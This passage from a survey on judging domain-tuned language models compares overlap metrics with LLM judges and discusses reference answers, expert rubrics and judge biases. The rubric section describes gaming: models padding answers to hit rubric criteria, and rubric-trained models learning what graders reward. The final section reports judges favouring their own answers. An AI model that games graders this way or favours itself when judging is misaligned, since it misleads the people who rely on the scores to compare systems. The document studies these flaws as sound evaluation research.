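| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5% | 0.260 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.7% | 0.654 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.0% | 0.328 |

AstroSage 70B had more astronomy knowledge than GPT-OSS 120B, an open general model from OpenAI, but earned half as many points on the olympiad. Olympiad problems require a derivation and a calculation, and the general model was much better at both. Lama and colleagues read some of the answers and found several that started from the right physical relation but stopped too early or made a mistake in the algebra or units. Such an answer can share a lot of vocabulary with the official solution.

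This comparison of a tuned model with a general one also doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. AstroSage is a tuned version of a 2024 model, and nobody has given GPT-OSS 120B the same astronomy training. Lama and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test tuned versions of newer models.

### A second judge

GPT-5 could have favored the style of OpenAI's other models. To check, Lama and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore the five best models other than itself:

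| Model | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Answers given the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.431 | 0.532 | 62% |
| AstroSage 70B | 0.333 | 0.363 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.328 | 0.488 | 61% |

Large gaps between models hardly changed with the judge. GPT-OSS 120B led AstroSage 70B by 0.32 with one judge and 0.31 with the other. Small gaps changed more: GPT-5 scored AstroSage 70B level with GPT-OSS 20B, while Claude scored it 0.13 behind. GPT-5 did not consistently favor its own family, since Claude gave both GPT-OSS models higher scores than GPT-5 did.

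Changing the judge therefore moved one model's score by 0.16, more than twice AstroSage 70B's lead over Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was not among the five, so that lead depends on GPT-5's scoring alone. No astronomer graded the answers, but both judges could check them against an official solution, which leaves less room for taste than an open question without a reference.

### Agriculture and law

Tuning an agricultural model raised its overlap scores far more than its judged quality. In *AgriGPT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on agricultural text and 342,000 question-answer pairs. They used the same system, based on DeepSeek-R1, to produce both the training pairs and the 12,780 test items, and filtered out test items that were too similar to the training data. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored answers out of 35 across seven qualities.

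| Model | BLEU (0 to 100) | ROUGE-L (0 to 100) | Judge (0 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgriGPT | 16.5 | 30.3 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 12.4 | 27.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 26.3 | 22.0 |

AgriGPT's BLEU score was almost double GPT-4o's, but its judge score was only 5% higher. Yang and colleagues interpret the two kinds of score as agreeing, and the scores do correlate at +0.88 across all twelve models. Much of that correlation comes from three models that did badly on everything. Without those three, the correlation is +0.64.

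In a separate comparison, tuning raised Qwen3-8B's BLEU from 12.5 to 16.3, while retrieval alone raised it only to 13.4. This resembles the electrocardiography result. But Yang and colleagues did not publish a judge score for untuned Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell whether tuning also raised its judge score.

A legal study is a clear counterexample to the idea that judges prefer general models. In *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025) gave models the facts and the court's reasoning from Saudi commercial cases and asked for the ruling. They tuned models on 3,752 cases and tested them on 538 from the same public database. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, also one of the models tested, and it was given the real ruling. Its average score was 5.89 out of 10 for its own untuned answers and 7.44 for the tuned version's. With tuning,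 BLEU also rose from 0.02 to 0.26.

The gains were uneven, however. Consistency rose by 2.7 points and clarity by 2.4, but faithfulness to the real ruling rose by only 0.4. Much of what tuning taught was probably the form of a Saudi ruling. With one similar case in its prompt, a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, got halfway to its tuned ROUGE-1 score without any training. Learning the form is a real improvement here because court rulings have a required form, but it would not be for a cardiologist's explanation.

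The strength of the starting model matters in law as well. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), earlier legal models did worse than most of the recent general models at predicting which charge and article of law apply. The paper attributes this to weak base models. Its own legal model, built on the newer Qwen3-8B, had the best overall score in its comparison.

### One base model, four sets of training data

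Comparing tuned versions of one model removes differences in strength. In *EmbGen*, Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues (2026) tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on data from four methods, each of which uses a language model to turn documents into training text. The table shows results on 250 questions about European cities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and references, and a different model wrote the training data. GPT-5 was given the reference and counted an answer as correct if its facts were right and it left out nothing essential.

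| Source of training data | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.108 | 0.182 | 0.251 | 4.2% |
| EntiGraph | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.224 | 0.8% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.308 | 5.4% |
| InstructLab | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.261 | 26.6% |
| EmbGen | 0.201 | 0.338 | 0.228 | 28.2% |

Knowledge-Instruct scored highest on BLEU-1 and METEOR but gave hardly more correct answers than the untuned model. EmbGen gave the most correct answers but scored lower on METEOR than the untuned model. ROUGE-1 matched correctness better, ranking the two most accurate versions first.

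The judge's scores clearly reflected what two of these models had learned. Overlap also rose, even though different models had written the training data and the references, so it can rise for reasons other than shared wording. Questions about cities involve many names and dates, which a correct answer must reproduce exactly.

### Which explanations survive

The weakest rival explanation is that judges miss facts that the tuned models learned. GPT-5 credited such facts in the city questions and probably in the olympiad, while the university's human experts marked the tuned models down. An overly strict judge may still lower a tuned model's place in a close ranking. Some of what a model learns deserves no credit, such as the errors that Hosen traced to the training data.

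A judge's bias toward a certain style also mainly affects close rankings. It can't explain the university ratings or GPT-OSS 120B's lead in astronomy, which held under both judges.

Tuning does damage models, but the damage seems to be largely the same brevity that raises their overlap scores. After Shi and colleagues tuned three models on short factual answers, scores fell by an average of 35 points on four general tests that require written answers, but changed by no more than three points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across 60 tuned models, accuracy fell most where answers had shortened most. The models apparently still had the knowledge but no longer followed detailed instructions or worked through a problem before answering. AgriGPT scored within 0.6 points of its base model on MMLU and two other general tests, but tests of this kind would probably not have revealed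 such damage.

Forgetting is also avoidable. The AstroLLaMA models often did worse than the models they started from, partly because they had too little training in following instructions. AstroSage's training added millions of instruction examples, and its weights were then averaged with those of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama. AstroSage 70B beat its general-purpose counterpart on the olympiad, whereas AstroLLaMA 3 8B lost to its counterpart.

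Greater strength best explains why the judge rates a general model higher than a tuned one when the two have different origins, as in astronomy and law. It does not explain why the tuned model scores higher on overlap in those cases. Learned wording remains the best explanation for that, because overlap rose sharply in agriculture and at the university, where training answers and references shared sources, but not in astronomy, where as far as anyone knows they did not. Rewarding overlap directly also has little effect on quality. When Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to raise its ROUGE-L, human evaluators found its success rate only about 3% higher than before.

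## What an LLM judge is asked and what it is shown

How well an LLM judge agrees with experts depends heavily on which task it does. In the astronomy study, GPT-5 checked each answer against an official solution, while in *HREF*, GPT-4 chose between two answers without a reference.

### From prompt to score

A judge's instructions are a piece of text, the prompt. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, published the full prompts they used to grade answers about business and finance. One of them has four parts, with labels to show where each text begins and ends:

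1. The instructions. The model must act as an impartial judge of correctness. It will receive a reference answer, which "is always correct", and must start by comparing the two answers and identifying mistakes. After its explanation, it must write "Correct" or "Incorrect" in double square brackets, so that a program can find the verdict.
2. The question.
3. The reference answer.
4. The answer to grade.

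The judge writes its explanation before its verdict so that the verdict can draw on the mistakes the judge has just listed. This works because each token a model writes depends on the text before it.

This prompt covers only correctness. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a more general one, in which the judge chooses the better of two answers or declares a tie. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but must not let length affect the choice, although a longer answer will usually have more depth and detail. Given a correct two-line answer and a correct two-page answer, a judge should pass both under the first prompt but could reasonably prefer the longer one under the second.

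Other judges give grades. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) had models grade answers to scientific questions from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including readability, correctness and completeness, with guidelines for each grade. Whole-number grades produce many ties. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one remedy, which is to average the grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2.

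A judge that picks the better of two answers doesn't need a scale, but its choice can't show that both are wrong. The choice may also depend on which answer comes first. Krumdick and colleagues therefore ran each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Krumdick and colleagues ran every judgment five times and took the majority, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently. If the runs are independent and a judge is right 70% of the time on some answer, the majority of five is right 84% of the time, but if the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time.

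Rewording a prompt seems to matter less than adding information to it. Krumdick and colleagues wrote a second set of prompts with the same content and got very similar results. In a study that Genovese and colleagues review, GPT-4o graded 94 medical answers on a scale from 0 to 3, and its grades differed from a clinician's by an average of 1.20. Adding graded examples to the prompt reduced that difference to 0.94, and adding detailed guidelines reduced it to 0.62.

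### What a reference changes

In the heart-drug example, the wrong answer had "shortens" in place of "prolongs" but still got very high overlap scores. A reference-guided judge can catch the error by comparing the two verbs, even if its training data contained nothing about the drug. Because some drugs do shorten the QT interval, a reference-free judge can catch the error only if the model has learned what this drug does. That is likely for a drug that doctors have prescribed for decades, but not for one released after the model was trained.

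Both judges should accept the technical answer, "discontinue it because it delays ventricular repolarisation", which scored almost zero on overlap. But even the reference-guided judge needs some medical knowledge to match this answer to the reference. The judge prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) forbids external knowledge. Taken literally, that rule would stop the judge from treating delayed repolarisation and a longer QT interval as the same thing.

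A reference doesn't help a judge assess claims it doesn't cover. Suppose an answer also recommends a dose of potassium, which the reference neither supports nor contradicts. A strict judge may reject the recommendation even if it is good, and a lenient one may accept it even if it is bad. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that checks statements about patients against their medical records. It often labeled clinicians' own statements "Not Supported" because they included details missing from the record.

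A reference-guided judge is still partly limited by having only one reference. If the reference is one cardiologist's answer about the raised ST segment, the judge may pass the other cardiologist's answer because it doesn't contradict the reference, or fail it because it omits the reference's main point. The prompt has to specify which criterion the judge should apply.

### MedThink-Bench

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference a reference makes to an LLM judge. Its test, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult questions from ten areas of medicine. Ten medical experts wrote out the reasoning for the questions step by step. Twelve models answered the questions and explained their reasoning, and experts scored the explanations. The main LLM judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

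In the reference-guided version, the judge received the experts' steps one at a time and decided whether the model's explanation supported each. The score was the fraction of steps supported. In the reference-free version, the judge received only the question, the answer and the explanation. It estimated how many steps the question required, then how many of them the explanation contained.

| Score | Pearson correlation with experts' scores | Kendall's tau with experts' model ranking |
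|---|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT, BERTScore | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

The Pearson correlations are for individual answers, and their ranges cover the twelve models. Twelve models make 66 pairs. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.88 means the reference-guided judge ordered 62 of those pairs as the experts did. The reference-free judge matched the experts on 35, only slightly more than the 33 expected by chance.

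The reference-free judge also scored the explanations far too high. Its averages for the twelve models ran from 0.82 to 0.91, while the experts' ran from 0.45 to 0.76. A judge that has to identify the necessary steps itself may list only those it finds in the explanation, which would inflate its scores. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, gave its highest average to Med42-70B, the model that the experts rated lowest.

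Part of the reference-guided judge's success may come from the study's design. Zhou and colleagues say in one place that the experts decided for themselves which steps were necessary, and in another that they checked whether the written steps were present, which is what the judge did. If the second description is accurate, the high correlations show that GPT-4o-mini can apply an expert's checklist, but not that the checklist captures everything an expert would care about.

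The formula also resembles ROUGE recall in that a false step doesn't lower the score as long as the right steps are present. This may help explain why both the experts and the reference-guided judge gave Google's medical model, MedGemma-27B, the highest score for reasoning, even though it chose the correct final answer on only 38% of questions. OpenAI's o3 chose the correct answer most often, on 69%. Zhou and colleagues point out that some wrong answers had partly valid reasoning and some right answers had flawed reasoning.

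A reference answer does not help a judge that is too weak to use it. Zhou and colleagues had ten judges score the explanations by Llama-3.3-70B. The larger models gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave 0.70 to 0.89. Grading the whole test with GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, while the experts needed about 62 hours.

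### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested the more specific idea that a judge without a reference is reliable only on questions it can answer itself. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The team dropped the 14% of answers that received no clear verdict.

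Five of the six models then acted as judges. Because people had already graded these models' own answers, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the human verdicts, when the judge graded one answer at a time:

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
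|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly. These questions are probably harder to grade in general, but that can't be the main reason, because giving the judges a human reference restored most of their agreement with people. Over all questions, the small Qwen model with a human reference agreed with people more (0.63) than GPT-4o did without one (0.47).

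Krumdick and colleagues also tested overlap scores on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. METEOR's kappa was 0.28, ROUGE's 0.26 and BLEU's 0.15, so they picked the correct answer about 58% to 64% of the time. Every judge given a human reference did better, but some judges without one did no better than the overlap scores, which always use a reference.

As in MedThink-Bench, the human graders and the LLM judges worked from the same material. The human graders saw the reference answers and were told to treat them as correct, which must account for some of the gain. The analysts had also chosen questions with unambiguous answers, such as how to book a two-year telephone lease, and a reference is more useful for these than for questions with several good answers.

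### Wrong references

A reference has to be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had confirmed were correct. Without a reference, kappa was 0.46, and it fell further, to 0.21, when Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references to make them wrong.

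Wrong references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench questions. One answer gives the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3.

Judges do not always follow a wrong reference. When one reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the error and passed the correct answer, despite its instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, and treated this as a flaw to fix through training. That makes sense if experts have checked the references. If another model wrote them and nobody checked, as with the study-abroad data that Hosen examined, a judge that followed them would reward the same errors that raise overlap scores.

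### Do stronger judges still need a reference?

If judges need references mainly for questions they cannot answer, better models should need them less. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) partly supports this. It tested eleven open models as judges on five datasets, and weaker judges tended to gain the most from a reference. But a reference still raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the stronger judges, from 79.4% to 84.6%. In a smaller test on deliberately misleading answers, leading commercial models also judged better with human-edited references.

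*From Text to Voice* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, with and without the correct answer. Both ranked three voice models in much the same order either way, but gave higher scores when they didn't have the answer. The judges checked commands that the voice models sent to other programs, which takes no expert knowledge, and three models are too few to test a ranking properly.

The most relevant recent result for expert questions comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which asked three newer models to compare the same pairs of answers that clinical specialists compared, with no examples or extra guidance. The average Kendall's tau with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers. The judges mostly agreed with the specialists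 about which system was best, but not about the order of the others.

Stronger models have therefore not made reference-free judging safe in medicine. The study did not test whether a reference would have fixed these rankings. None of these three studies gave current judges the same hard expert questions with and without a reference, which would be the direct test.

### Rubrics written by experts

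A reference answer combines the facts that matter with one writer's choices about wording, order and emphasis. A rubric lists what matters as separate criteria, and the judge checks each one. This should help most with omissions, which judges detect less reliably than errors. In another study that Genovese and colleagues review, five open models assessed 1,080 answers to patients' questions. They matched the experts' labels 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68% on whether it left something out.

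The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending in a message for the model to answer. TechRound reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or a penalty. A typical criterion is that the answer includes a particular fact or avoids jargon. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned relative to the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

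Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, applied the same method to law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, and the negative ones describe faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The score for one answer is

Score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

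A made-up rubric for the heart drug shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Wrong answer | Plain answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the drug prolongs the QT interval, in any wording | +10 | no | yes | yes |
| Advises stopping the drug | +7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Warns of a dangerous heart rhythm | +3 | no | no | no |
| States that the drug shortens the QT interval | −8 | yes | no | no |
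| Score | | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The positive weights add up to 20. The wrong answer earns 7 − 8 = −1 point, and the other two earn 17 each. The wrong answer had scored highest on every overlap metric. A model's overall score is its average over all tasks, or zero if that average is negative.

The scores depend on how the experts phrase the criteria. Suppose the last criterion becomes "does not state that the drug shortens the QT interval", worth +8. The maximum is now 28, the wrong answer scores 7/28 = 0.25, and the others score 25/28 = 0.89. Akyürek and colleagues compare categories of criteria with a second formula, which gives these same values for either phrasing. Oddly, it would also give a blank answer 8/28 = 0.29 for avoiding the error.

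### How accurately a judge applies a rubric

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 as a grader by comparing its verdicts with doctors' verdicts. GPT-4.1 and the doctors agreed about as well as doctors agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The UK government's *HealthBench*, a version of the test that anyone can run, has a separate task for repeating this check with other graders.

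Akyürek and colleagues ran a similar check on 101 tasks. Two experts and several models marked every criterion as met or not met for answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking nearly everything as met. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. It isn't very surprising that a small model can match an expert here, because checking whether an answer advises stopping a drug takes much less knowledge than deciding whether to advise it.

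Newer models seem to agree with experts at least as well. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), kappa was 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.715 for GPT-5.4, although the tasks and experts differ from those in PRBench. *Legal Research Bench* uses GPT-5.4 as its grader because its errors were more balanced. It wrongly failed 1.3 criteria for every one it wrongly passed, compared with more than three for the Gemini and Claude judges.

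The balance matters because an answer in that test passes only if it meets every criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a ten-criterion task will fail 26% of the time. Under HealthBench's formula, the same errors would lower its score by only about 3%.

### Incomplete rubrics and answers written to fit them

A rubric can still mark down good answers, because it is largely one expert's answer divided into parts. One PRBench task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets after a market shock without a forced sale. An answer earns 10 points for giving at least three numerical warning signs and another 10 for naming all four steps on the rubric's list. Another expert might give two warning signs and a different plan, and lose 20 points for advice that would work just as well.

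Akyürek and colleagues had other experts review the criteria, and these reviewers endorsed 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. The reviewers marked existing criteria and did not write their own rubrics for comparison, so their endorsement is good evidence that the listed criteria are sound but much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

Conversely, an answer can meet the criteria without being good. Since most criteria give points for including something, a model can raise its score by mentioning everything that might be on the list. A false statement lowers the score only if an expert anticipated it and wrote a negative criterion for it. For example, an answer with the right advice about the heart drug and an invented dose would still score 0.85 on the rubric above.

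However, a long answer does not guarantee a high score. On PRBench's finance tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers were much shorter than Claude Sonnet 4.5's but scored about as well. Claude's answers were nearly twice as long as those of the top-scoring models.

The risk grows when developers train models on rubrics, which Akyürek and colleagues say researchers have begun to do. Such training rewards meeting more criteria, whether or not a reader would find the answers better. If the same experts write the training and test rubrics, a model can learn what those experts tend to reward, much as the electrocardiography models learned how Llama phrased its answers. Akyürek and colleagues kept some of their tasks private, which will help detect models trained on the public ones. These tasks would not reveal a model that had learned the rubric writers' general habits, because the same pool of experts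 presumably wrote both sets.

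## The biases of LLM judges and which models they favour

An LLM judge with a good prompt and a correct reference can still prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described biases toward answers in certain positions in the prompt, longer answers, and answers written by the judge itself. Later studies looked at the effects of formatting and tone, and at judges that grade too generously or too harshly.

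A preference is a bias only if the feature behind it does not make the answer better. Suppose a judge chooses a 300-word answer about the raised ST segment over a 60-word one. If the extra 240 words explain how the ECG changes over hours and days, a cardiologist would probably choose the longer answer too. If they only rephrase the first 60, the judge is biased. Counting how often longer answers win can't distinguish these cases. An experimenter has to change one feature, keep the content the same and see whether the verdict changes.

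### Order of presentation

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor the answer shown first, or the one shown second. Researchers measure it by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. When the order decided the verdict, the judges mostly favored the first answer.

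Many newer judges show less position bias, but not all. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set. Each judge received every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from 50% by 0.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen's verdicts were also almost perfectly repeatable, so a majority vote over several runs would not have removed the bias. On JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers, the median judge changed 17% of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 9% on MT-Bench.

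A judge's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. But when it compared pairs of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on their order in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases on the same dataset. In Pakull, Warmer and colleagues' *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026), six open models compared German hospital discharge summaries and reversed 17% to 34% of their verdicts.

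The usual correction, which Krumdick and colleagues also used, is to record a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this on five judges from 2024 and 2025. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes from 63.5% to 68.2% and the other judges' by 3 points or less. On 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, it lowered every judge's agreement, with GPT-4o's falling from 73% to 62%, because a tie counts as a mistake when there is a right answer. Asking for criterion scores and step-by-step reasoning in both orders worked better on MT-Bench, raising Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5%.

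Soumik also reports almost no position bias, but that test used two identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. Zheng and colleagues' judges passed the same test and still failed when the answers were only similar. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that found position bias strongest when two answers are close in quality.

If the judge sees the two answers in random order, or in both orders, position bias favours neither a general nor a domain-tuned model, though it can hide a small difference between them. If the order is fixed, the bias favours the same model on every question. A bias of 8.3 points would then turn an even split into a 58 to 42 win.

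### Longer answers

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra words add. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2.

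Current judges still give longer answers better grades. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians, then had the same models grade and rank all the answers. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the order and the model that wrote the answer.

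That figure doesn't show how much of the preference is bias, because a model's longer answers may also be more complete. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), which used cases from Kenya, the models wrote much longer answers than the clinicians, left out less, and included hardly any more irrelevant material. Experts may also prefer longer texts. Lawyers in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) generally preferred the longer of two legal documents, perhaps because they associate length with precision.

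Soumik used two sets of answer pairs to separate the effects of length and completeness. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. The padding score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

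| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96% |

(GPT-4o's padding score was −0.04, and it also did well on the cut answers.)

A judge that always chose the longer text would score 100% on the cut answers, so the padded answers are needed to distinguish it from a judge that recognizes completeness. Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded extra length only when it added something. However, its score of −0.12 amounts to six pairs out of 50, so it may not prefer short answers. Elaboration can also make an explanation clearer without adding facts. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes a stricter test that pads an answer with its own repeated sentences, making the longer version plainly worse.

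Norman and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that verbosity has become much less of a practical concern. For all 21 judges, they found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. But they used one prompt, switched off the models' built-in reasoning and did not pad any answers. If the better answers in a test set tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation, so a value this close to zero is hard to interpret. Their result and Ansari and colleagues' can both be right because the tasks and prompts differ, but neither can replace a padding test on the questions at hand.

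Length bias puts most domain-tuned models at a disadvantage because tuning tends to shorten their answers, as it did in the electrocardiography study. The bias would help a tuned model only if its training answers were long.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction for length is a regression. AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, and a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

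P(model wins) = logistic(θₘ − θ_b + φ × tanh(Δ ÷ s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first part, θₘ − θ_b, is the general difference between the model and the baseline. In the second part, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict for this model. Tanh levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last part accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the corrected score, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero and average the probabilities over the instructions.

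Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, φ is 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, which the logistic function converts to a 68% chance of winning. If the two answers were the same length, the chance would be 50%.

The correction made the score much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible, while its corrected win rate only moved from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised an older GPT-4 with short answers 20 places on the leaderboard. Across 38 models, Spearman's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07 for that gain.

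The regression can't distinguish padding from content. If a model's longer answers win because they mention a drug interaction that the shorter ones omit, the formula removes some of the credit for that too. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a later analysis that attributed the success of longer answers mainly to the information they added. Its remedy was to compare answers of similar length. The corrected score can also still be manipulated somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users, so a closer match to their votes doesn't show that the correction brings a judge closer to experts.

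### The judge's own writing

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own answers higher than they deserve. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. They considered their data too limited to show whether the judges have this bias. A controlled test is also difficult, because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality.

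Ansari and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge:

Rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

The judges received the answers in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The first two columns below follow from the published win rates and rank biases. Rank 1 is the best and 8 the worst.

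| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the other seven | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

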